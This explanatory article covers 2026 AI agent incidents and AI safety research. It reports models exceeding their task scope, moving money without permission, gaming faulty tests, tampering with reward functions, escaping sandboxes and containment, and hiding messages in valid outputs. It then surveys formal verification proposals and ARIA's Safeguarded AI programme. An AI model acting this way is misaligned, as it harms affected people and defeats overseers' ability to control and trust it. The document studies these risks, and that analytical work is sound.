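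The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately provided an internet connection in a test that asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with the safeguards against cyberattacks switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. This rate comes from one attack exercise, so it is weak evidence of how often a released model, with its safeguards on, would do this in everyday work.

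In September Anthropic judged the behaviour in the four earlier incidents unlikely to arise in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The cases it published a month later came from ordinary tasks, so a model can work around a restriction even when nobody has told it to attack. Those cases were much milder, however, so Anthropic's judgement may still be right about break-ins.

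### How feedback changes a model's behaviour

A model's behaviour can change during a task even though its weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed. Its earlier actions and their results become part of the text it reads before its next action.

*Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) examines how feedback loops can lead to harm. Reward hacking means scoring well without doing what the designer wanted. It usually happens during training, but the paper shows that a model can also do it within a single task.

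"Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking" describes two ways in which feedback can lead a model to cause harmful side effects while pursuing an objective. In the first, the model repeatedly revises its output in response to feedback. In the paper's example, a model wrote Twitter posts, saw which ones attracted more engagement, and rewrote them over several rounds. Engagement rose, but the posts also became more toxic. Nobody had asked for toxic posts, but the feedback measured only engagement.

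In the second, the model changes its plan. An agent asked to pay a bill gets an error because the account holds too little money, then moves money from another account without permission. The same thing happens with the visa forms, except that a failed page prompts the change instead of an error message.

Testing one answer at a time can't detect either process, so Pan and colleagues recommended testing models over more rounds of feedback and adding unusual events such as errors. Their experiments used models that are now far out of date.

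In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in newer models that write programs. In their experiments, a model writes a program, sees one test that the program failed, and can then revise its code. The researchers made some of the tests wrong, as can happen when software generates them.

Suppose a program must return the larger of two numbers, but a faulty test requires 3 for the inputs 3 and 5, so a correct program fails. The model might then add a special case that returns 3 for those inputs, which passes the test but makes the program wrong. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the model's first program passed all 16 hidden tests, but the program it wrote after following the faulty feedback failed most of them.

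Both open-weight and proprietary models gave up correct programs when they received misleading feedback. Training on conversations with deliberately wrong test results made models more robust, but Chen and colleagues still consider the problem significant. These models could change only their own code and not the tests, so misleading feedback can cause a model to make mistakes even without internet access or any weakness in its surroundings.

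The training method relies on a property called one-step recoverability. Whatever the model wrote last time, its next program can still be completely correct, so a mistake costs at most one turn's reward. In symbols, if *R*(s, a) is the reward between 0 and 1 for writing program *a* after history *s*, then

−1 ≤ R(s, a) − max R(s, a′) ≤ 0

where the maximum is over every program *a′* that the model could have written instead. This is reasonable for drafts of a program. But an agent on the live internet can't take back a form it has submitted, so one that is used to fixing its mistakes on the next turn may act too early.

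### Training on tasks with no honest solution

Feedback explains how an agent gets from an obstacle to a workaround, but not why it keeps going. Anthropic suspects that training environments are part of the reason. It found that defects in these environments, such as tasks that allow cheating or can't be completed without it, account for a disproportionate share of misaligned behaviour. When it froze changes to its training environments for about a month in spring 2026, it flagged over 10% of the environments in use for these and other defects.

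Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 real environments where it could cheat. Researchers then placed it in simulations based partly on the 2026 incidents. Another language model made up the response to every tool call. The trained model tried to break out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated systems belonging to other companies. It also tampered with the function that calculated its own reward.

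The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did nothing as severe in the same simulations. This is good evidence that training on broken tasks can make a model reckless. It is less certain that such training caused the real incidents, and Anthropic says cheating in training was not the sole cause.

The experiment also shows that a closed test can reveal a strong tendency to misbehave without endangering anyone. But good behaviour in such a test is weaker evidence than misbehaviour, because the model encounters only the difficulties that the simulation produces. Brooks made the same objection to simulated robots.

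### What past behaviour can rule out

Even many good test results can't always show what an agent will do when its environment changes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much such results can show in principle. It assumes that the agent has an internal model of the world and prefers actions it expects to lead to better outcomes. Observers can see how the agent behaves in one environment, but they can't see its internal model. Many models may fit the same behaviour and lead to different choices elsewhere.

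Observers can rule out an action in the new environment only if, under every internal model that fits the observations, the agent would expect some other action to do better.

An invented example shows how demanding this is. Suppose an agent assigns every outcome a value between 0 and 1. A practice page fails to load in a share *p* of its test runs. In those runs, stopping is worth 0.9 to the agent on average, and continuing on the real site is worth 0.2. The agent then moves to an environment where the page never loads.

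For the share *p*, the observers can use the test results. In the other runs the page did load, so they never saw what stopping or continuing would have been worth if it had failed. Those runs may have differed in some way that nobody recorded, so either choice could have been worth anything from 0 to 1. Overall, stopping is worth at least 0.9*p*, and continuing is worth at most 0.2*p* + (1 − *p*). The observers can rule out continuing only if

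0.9p > 0.2p + (1 − p)

which requires *p* to be above about 59%. If the page failed in 80% of the test runs, stopping is worth at least 0.72 and continuing at most 0.36, so they know that the agent will stop. If it failed in 10%, the figures are 0.09 and 0.92, and the observers can't rule out either choice.

The agent in this example behaves sensibly in every test where the page fails. The tests still prove little if such failures are rare, and they prove nothing if the testers discard those runs as faulty. Testers can address this by testing the agent under the changed conditions or by making further assumptions about how the two environments are related. For example, if they knew that pages fail purely at random, the runs with a failed page would be representative of all runs, and could be enough even if they were a small share of the total.

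The result applies to predictions from behaviour alone. Anthropic is also trying to examine the models' internal states, which might show whether a model believed it was in a simulation. But the theory assumes that the agent's choices are consistent and that the observers know what it values. Neither is certain for a language model, which makes prediction even harder.

### Training without the internet

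If nobody can predict what an agent will do on the live internet, a developer can disconnect the agent. Both companies have done this for much of their research.

By July, OpenAI had disclosed that its models escaped from a sealed test environment during an evaluation. In August, the company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run after an unreleased model accessed external systems in a cybersecurity test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). By 16 October, it had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

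A week later, OpenAI announced that its frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations on 9 October and plans to keep it off until it has confirmed that its new monitoring tools reliably catch unintended actions. The tools blocked every case in Anthropic's October report, but Anthropic already knew about those cases, so this result doesn't show how many new ones the tools would miss.

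Cutting an agent off from its environment provides a kind of guarantee. If nothing the model produces can leave the sandbox, it can't submit a form to the police, whatever it learned in training. Like the proof for PocketFlow, this argument requires no assumptions about the model. It also requires no description of the websites the agent could otherwise have reached.

The assumption that an agent's environment is isolated failed several times in 2026. The environment in Anthropic's four incidents was supposed to be offline. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI then used its strongest models to attack its own containment, according to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The models escaped from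 hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that should have been isolated. OpenAI strengthened its defences before resuming training.

Such attacks can't show that no path remains. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* sets out the company's goal of writing safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system's risks are acceptable. It acknowledges that these arguments are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

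Monitoring provides a second layer. OpenAI's monitors automatically stop a training job if they detect that the model has reached the internet, and the company can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Such a halt could interrupt a long attack, but an agent can submit a form in much less time. In its high-risk evaluations, Anthropic uses a classifier to block suspicious tool calls before they run, but this only works if the classifier recognises the call as suspicious.

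The response arguably went too far. Anthropic describes the real-world impact of its October cases as minimal, and the false tip never reached a detective. Anthropic ran some of its tests on the live internet because it wanted to grade Claude on real-world tasks. An offline copy of the web contains only the pages someone chose to copy, which may not include a murder tip line, so testers who work offline are less likely to discover this kind of failure before customers do.

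The small impact is only partly reassuring. The site treated the tip as spam, but nothing the agent did made that more likely, and another site might have passed the tip on.

Disconnecting agents from the internet also can't protect people once the product is in use, because customers want agents that search the web, fill in forms and send messages. Clearer instructions would help, and Anthropic thinks they might have prevented some of its cases, but it notes that people give agents vague tasks every day. Rules on individual tool calls can help too, but a rule requiring the user's approval before the agent submits any form would also interrupt the agent whenever it used a search box that works as a form.

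## The proposal to prove AI systems safe against a model of the world

Disconnecting an agent from the internet works because nobody then has to know how the outside world would respond to it, but many useful agents have to act on that world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that such an agent submit its plan or program for checking, and that the plan take effect only if it comes with a mathematical proof that its consequences are acceptable. ACAS X already has a proof of this kind, which covers its advice together with a model of flight. The proposal extends the idea to much more capable systems, and to fields such as medicine, biology and the climate.

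### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues call an environment model a world model, which predicts the consequences of any output from the AI. A safety specification defines mathematically which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier determines whether the AI meets the specification in that world model. If it does, the verifier produces a certificate that outsiders can check.

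Suppose an AI sets drug doses in a hospital. A proof about the AI alone could show that it never prescribes more than 50 mg. To show that no dose harms a patient, the proof would also need a model of how patients' bodies respond to the drug. The definition therefore requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to allow for too many possibilities instead of too few.

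The guarantee must be quantitative but need not be absolute. A verifier might prove that a rule always holds, or that the chance of breaking it is at most one in a million. It might also only estimate that chance, if the estimate is sure to improve with more computing time. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to decide how much risk is acceptable, ideally through public deliberation.

The paper grades each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

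| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A learned simulator that nobody can inspect | Human judges assess the system | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Learned models of cause and effect, compared with scientists' own models | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | A standard set of tests |
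| 3 | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise | Randomised tests |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physical law | Logical formulas in which neural networks define some of the terms | An automated search for failures |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Formal parts that AI writes and people audit | The same search, guided by the system's internal state |
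| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | The same, starting where failures seem likeliest |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | A proved upper limit on the chance of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

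A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. The highest grade of world model is no model at all. PocketFlow's proved limit on tool calls comes close to this grade because it holds whatever the outside world does. For the same reason, the proof can't rule out harm that follows from a permitted call. A high grade for one component doesn't make up for a low grade in another. For example, if a level 10 proof relies on a level 1 simulator, people can read the proof but nobody understands the simulator.

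### How uncertainty enters the proof

The world model can include probabilities for events whose odds designers can estimate, such as rain. For other events, it can list the possible outcomes without odds, and the proof must then hold for every outcome listed. Computer scientists call this nondeterminism. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend it for human behaviour, because they doubt that anyone could build a model of people that is both accurate and understandable. A model for the braking robot, for example, could let a pedestrian walk in any direction at up to 3 m/s, without any theory of where pedestrians want to go.

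Such a model can be correct without being exact. Nora Ammann, a contributing author of the paper, gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If that is true and the specification requires nothing more precise, the proof holds.

The world model may also be wrong in a way that it makes no allowance for. If the chance of this is at most ε at each step, then a system with a proof for *n* steps will meet its specification with a probability of at least

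(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at one in 1,000, this is only about 37% after 1,000 steps. A controller that acts ten times a second takes that many steps in less than two minutes. To reach 99% over the same number of steps, ε would have to be about one in 100,000. Both percentages are lower limits, because an error in the model need not cause harm. The proof can't supply ε. Someone has to estimate it by comparing the model's predictions with what happens, so even a perfect certificate depends on tests.

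### A self-driving car with two guarantees

The most detailed example in the paper is a self-driving car. Its specification is a "rulebook", a set of rules in which some take priority over others. For example, if avoiding collisions ranks above staying in lane, the car may cross a lane marking to avoid a cyclist. A rule can be a temporal-logic formula like the ones for the water tank, a limit on a probability, or a quantity that the car should keep low.

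The world model is a set of driving scenarios. It has to describe the rest of the car, the road layout, the time of day and the weather. It also has to describe nearby road users, how they might behave, and what the people involved want. Experts would write some of these models, and others would come from data. Dalrymple and colleagues mention Scenic, a programming language for describing scenarios with random elements, which has had some success.

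Neural networks would still do much of the driving. Monitors would check whether conditions still match the world model, and a backup system would take over if they don't, preferably before the car leaves the conditions the model covers. The backup has a smaller specification and a world model that assumes less. For example, the main guarantee might assume a dry road and cover the whole rulebook, while the backup guarantee might allow for rain but cover only stopping without a collision.

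This is the Simplex architecture with a separate set of environment assumptions for each controller. The paper presents it as a design and does not report that anyone has built and verified such a car.

### Why Dalrymple and colleagues want more than tests

Dalrymple and colleagues justify this work by arguing that some AI systems will soon be at least as safety-critical as aircraft and nuclear power plants, and should meet standards at least as strict. They say tests alone can't show that a system meets those standards. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. An attacker could also hide a fault that appears only in response to a secret trigger.

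The paper concludes that a self-driving car that covers a million miles without needing help probably fails less than once per million miles. This is a little too strong, because a car that fails once per million miles on average would still have about a 37% chance of a clean record. The paper's caveat that other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to such cars is more important, because the old test results would then no longer apply.

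Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the rate to under 0.4% per decade. Andrew Dickson, a critic of the proposal, accepts that engineering models are useful but points out that engineers use them to estimate how likely a structure is to fail, and don't call these estimates guarantees. The history of bridges is therefore a reason to develop better theory, but it doesn't show that safety requires proof.

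### Who would produce the proofs

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained the software-testing tool Hypothesis, objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that no one can verify a large model's weights. Even a small language model has billions of them, far more than verification tools can handle. Ammann largely agrees, but replies that verifying the weights is unnecessary as long as the verifier can check what the AI produces.

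An output that passes the check could still carry a hidden message. Suppose an AI schedules power stations, and 1,024 schedules meet the specification. By choosing among them, it can send 10 bits of information to an accomplice, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Ammann proposes also requiring a proof that only one solution meets the specification. The AI can then only give that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Many practical problems have more than one good solution, so designers might have to settle for limiting the number of choices.

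The work of writing proofs was a serious obstacle when the paper appeared, but it is much less of one now, at least for software. Anthropic has reported proofs for 123 libraries, and Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, verified security properties of the software library behind the messaging service Signal. AI agents at Google DeepMind wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, and a proof checker accepted them. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which specify the security properties and describe how the processor behaves.

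That is about 250 lines of proof for each trusted line, so AI now does most of the writing. But the trusted lines describe a processor that engineers designed from a written standard, and no such standard exists for a patient or a river.

### Known physics, unknown biology

Dickson's main objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, whereas physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of rules. Even with the rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough. His example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021, whose engineers used a verification tool to show that the software wouldn't fail because of its own bugs. But about half of Mars missions have failed, and one analysis he cites attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

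The lander had a code-level guarantee, so this example doesn't rule out closed-loop proofs. ACAS X has a closed-loop proof, and the X-62A flew with a filter whose limits came from another. But the X-62A slightly exceeded its load limit because of the kind of gap between model and aircraft that worries Dickson.

Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the paper, answers that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday matter. Engineers can also design new systems that are easy to verify instead of having to verify existing ones.

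Machines that make DNA show how much this can help. Hatfield-Dodds understood an earlier paper by Max Tegmark and Omohundro to require such machines to prove that each DNA sequence is safe for humans, and said this would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro says they meant that a safety board would approve a list of sequences and the machine would be provably unable to make any others. The proof would need a model of the machine and of ways to tamper with it, but not of biology. Biologists would still have to decide what goes on the list.

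Omohundro's appeal to basic physics is less convincing. Knowing the laws of physics isn't enough to calculate what a living cell will do. Dalrymple and colleagues expect "immense computational complexity" here, and suggest building up from atoms to molecules to fluids in layers of approximation. Nobody has a chain of proofs linking such layers from atoms to an ecosystem.

They also argue that if AI systems become able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because an AI might have an accurate model that no human can read. It also needs only one working plan, while a proof of safety has to cover everything that might go wrong.

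Finally, proponents reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. That is true, but some approaches, such as a sandbox, require far fewer assumptions than others.

For biology, Ammann suggests a cautious simplification that avoids simulating a whole body. To show that a virus can't infect people, it would be enough to compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and prove that no pair lets the virus in. Ammann concedes that this test would also reject some helpful gene therapies. The test would cover only infection, but the paper's example of DNA screening includes toxic substances too.

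When proofs take less effort to produce, engineers can try many versions of a world model and find out which assumptions the result depends on, but the proofs don't show whether those assumptions are true.

### The same bacterium in a tank and in a field

Suppose a company has engineered a soil bacterium that feeds nitrogen to crops. It grows the bacteria in a sealed 1,000-litre tank that must never exceed 40 °C.

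The water absorbs about 4.2 million joules for each degree it warms. The bacteria and the stirrer give off at most 20 kW, and the air supply enforces this limit because the bacteria need oxygen to produce heat that fast. The cooling system removes at least 30 kW but may take 60 s to reach full power, and the controller checks the temperature every 10 s. In the worst case, the tank warms for 70 s without any cooling:

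20,000 × 70 / 4,200,000 ≈ 0.33 °C

If the sensor may read 0.2 °C too low, the tank stays below 40 °C as long as the controller runs the cooling whenever the reading is 39.4 °C or more. If the engineers don't trust the figure for the delay, they can allow twice as long and start cooling at 39.1 °C, with almost no downside.

Now suppose an AI agent advises on whether to release the bacterium into fields. The table lists what the world model must contain in each case.

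| | Controller for the tank | Agent that advises on release |
|---|---|---|
| Main process | Heating and cooling of water | Growth and survival in every soil and season the bacterium might encounter |
| Spread | None while the tank is sealed | Wind, water, animals, farm machinery, and genes that pass to other microbes |
| Change over time | Wear in the pump and sensor | Mutation and natural selection |
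| People | Operators who may change the settings | Farmers, regulators and anyone else who acts on the advice |
| Harm | A temperature above 40 °C | Damage to health, harvests or wildlife, compared with not releasing it |
| Period | Minutes | Decades |
| Test of the model | Heat the tank and measure | Small trials, since only a release would test the whole model |

A cautious model is also far more restrictive in the field. Suppose trials show that the population multiplies by somewhere between 0.9 and 1.1 each week. If the company releases a million cells, after two years the population could be anywhere from about 17 cells to about 20 billion. The model is sound, but it allows for both near-extinction and a thriving wild population. If the specification forbids a lasting wild population, the verifier can't approve the release.

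The company could follow Omohundro's advice and design the bacterium to be easier to verify, for example by making it depend on a nutrient that soil doesn't contain. But mutations might remove this dependence. If that happens in one cell division in a billion, and the population goes through a trillion divisions before it dies out, about 1,000 cells will no longer need the nutrient. The proof would then need a model of how their descendants evolve.

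Ammann now directs a British research programme built on these ideas, and suggests in its May 2026 plan, *Safeguarded AI*, that verification in fields such as ecology and epidemiology may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. Checking for consistency could help scientists by revealing that two parts of a model contradict each other. But a consistent model can still be wrong about the bacterium, so a proof of consistency wouldn't guarantee a safe release.

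### Writing down what counts as harm

The specification for the tank is a single number. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that it is much harder to write a specification for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, since whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the world. A rule against advice the chatbot believes to be harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. A measurable substitute may stop working once an AI optimises for it. If the specification measures harm by hospital visits, for instance, an AI could meet it by discouraging sick people from going to hospital.

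In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young (2025) uses information theory to argue that any specification of an ambiguous concept like harm must be incomplete. Young prefers physical limits that hold whatever the software does.

Ammann replies that designers don't have to define harm in general. They can list the states to avoid in one particular setting, such as overloaded lines in a power grid, and publish the list for others to criticise. This works well for a power grid but badly when the effects depend on how someone reacts to a message. If the world model allows the reader to do anything, no message is provably safe, not even a weather forecast. To approve any message, the designers have to rule out some reactions, which requires a theory of human psychology. Ammann accepts that the approach doesn't suit chatbots.

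Language models can help people draft a specification and look for cases it misses, but the models also miss faults when they review each other's work. As proofs become easier to produce, a larger share of the remaining risk lies in the specification. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), Ammann accepts that specifying a real system correctly is still hard.

### Proof or threat modelling

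Hatfield-Dodds also argues that the three components only shift the problem to showing that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't.

A proof helps because it covers combinations of events that people don't think of, such as the slow drone that turned into a fast aircraft's path in Bak and Tran's search. The search could find this case only because the model included both aircraft and their speeds. A proof won't reveal a danger that is missing from the model, but someone asking what could go wrong might notice it.

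When a proof took years, teams had a good reason to choose threat modelling instead. AI can now write many proofs in weeks, so a team can more easily do both, and can use the threat model to decide what the world model must include.

Ammann argues that narrower uses of the approach are worth having, without claiming that it solves every problem with AI. Railways and passenger aircraft already benefit from similar methods, and supply chains and power grids could too. A certificate can also help parties that don't trust each other. For example, two governments might agree to limit AI training, and each could check a proof that the other's data centre had stayed within the limit, without seeing what the data centre was working on. They would also need hardware that neither could tamper with.

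Hatfield-Dodds doubts that AI would stay restricted to narrow, verified tools. Anyone can turn such a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying that action out. Making proofs easier to produce makes verified tools more competitive, but people can still build agents without proofs.

### When a monitor finds that the world model is wrong

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring the AI while it runs and switching to a backup if observations contradict the world model. Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea, but says it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. Monitoring does have a purpose, because the guarantee was always conditional on the world model being accurate. The remark is still a fair criticism of the name "guaranteed safe AI", which doesn't mention that condition.

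As with the robot on ice, the alarm may also come too late. With the tank there is time to respond, because it heats slowly and the controller can cut off the air if the temperature rises faster than the model allows. In the field, the alarm would come when someone sampled the bacterium somewhere it couldn't live according to the model. By then nobody could recall it, and no backup controller could help.

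Dalrymple and colleagues also propose certificates that expire, so that the AI stops or switches to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. Proofs that take less work to produce make frequent renewal more practical. But once the bacteria have been released, switching off the agent that advised on the release would have no effect on them.

### What happened to Safeguarded AI

The main practical test of the proposal is a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a research funder set up by the UK government. David Dalrymple was the programme's first director. Work began in mid-2024. ARIA aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should reach the world only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

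The original plan had three parts. Mathematicians and programmers would create a language for world models and specifications, along with tools for checking proofs. A non-profit organisation would receive £18 million to develop the machine learning. Other teams would then apply the gatekeeper to problems such as energy networks and clinical trials, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA funded 22 projects on the underlying theory. By April 2025 it had chosen nine teams for the applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

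In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have the necessary skills anyway. He had expected to reject every applicant, and ARIA put the £18 million into the tools instead.

ARIA later dropped the planned second phase of applications to physical systems but let existing projects finish. The programme had assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, in which case a gatekeeper could have offered a safer way to use it. ARIA says the pace of AI progress has proved this assumption false. Ammann, who had taken over as director, adds in the May 2026 plan that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Both developments support Hatfield-Dodds's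 doubts about whether people would accept such limits.

The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. Infrastructure such as power grids relies on internet connections, and Dalrymple wanted to protect it from AI-assisted attacks. He said he chose applications of this kind because information technology gives feedback much faster, so the programme can have an effect sooner, and because people will need good tools to oversee the research that AI systems carry out on their own. There was also a precedent in a US military research programme, which between 2012 and 2017 produced verified flight-control software, including some for a crewed helicopter, that expert attackers couldn't break into.

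ARIA opened a £20 million call in May 2026 for teams to verify important software in eight-week sprints, with independent attackers testing the results of each sprint. By early December it was backing eight projects with £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices.

ARIA changed course before anyone had built the gatekeeper, and moved the programme to the field where world models are easiest to write. This doesn't show that the original idea fails, but its hardest claim, that people can build world models good enough to guarantee what a powerful AI does outside a computer, remains untested.

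One of the remaining projects on physical systems concerns pharmaceutical supply chains. Its team interviewed more than 80 people who work in them, built mathematical models of the main processes and identified promising uses. The team is now working with companies to build and test the systems. Ammann still hopes to return to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve, but the programme is due to end in late 2027.
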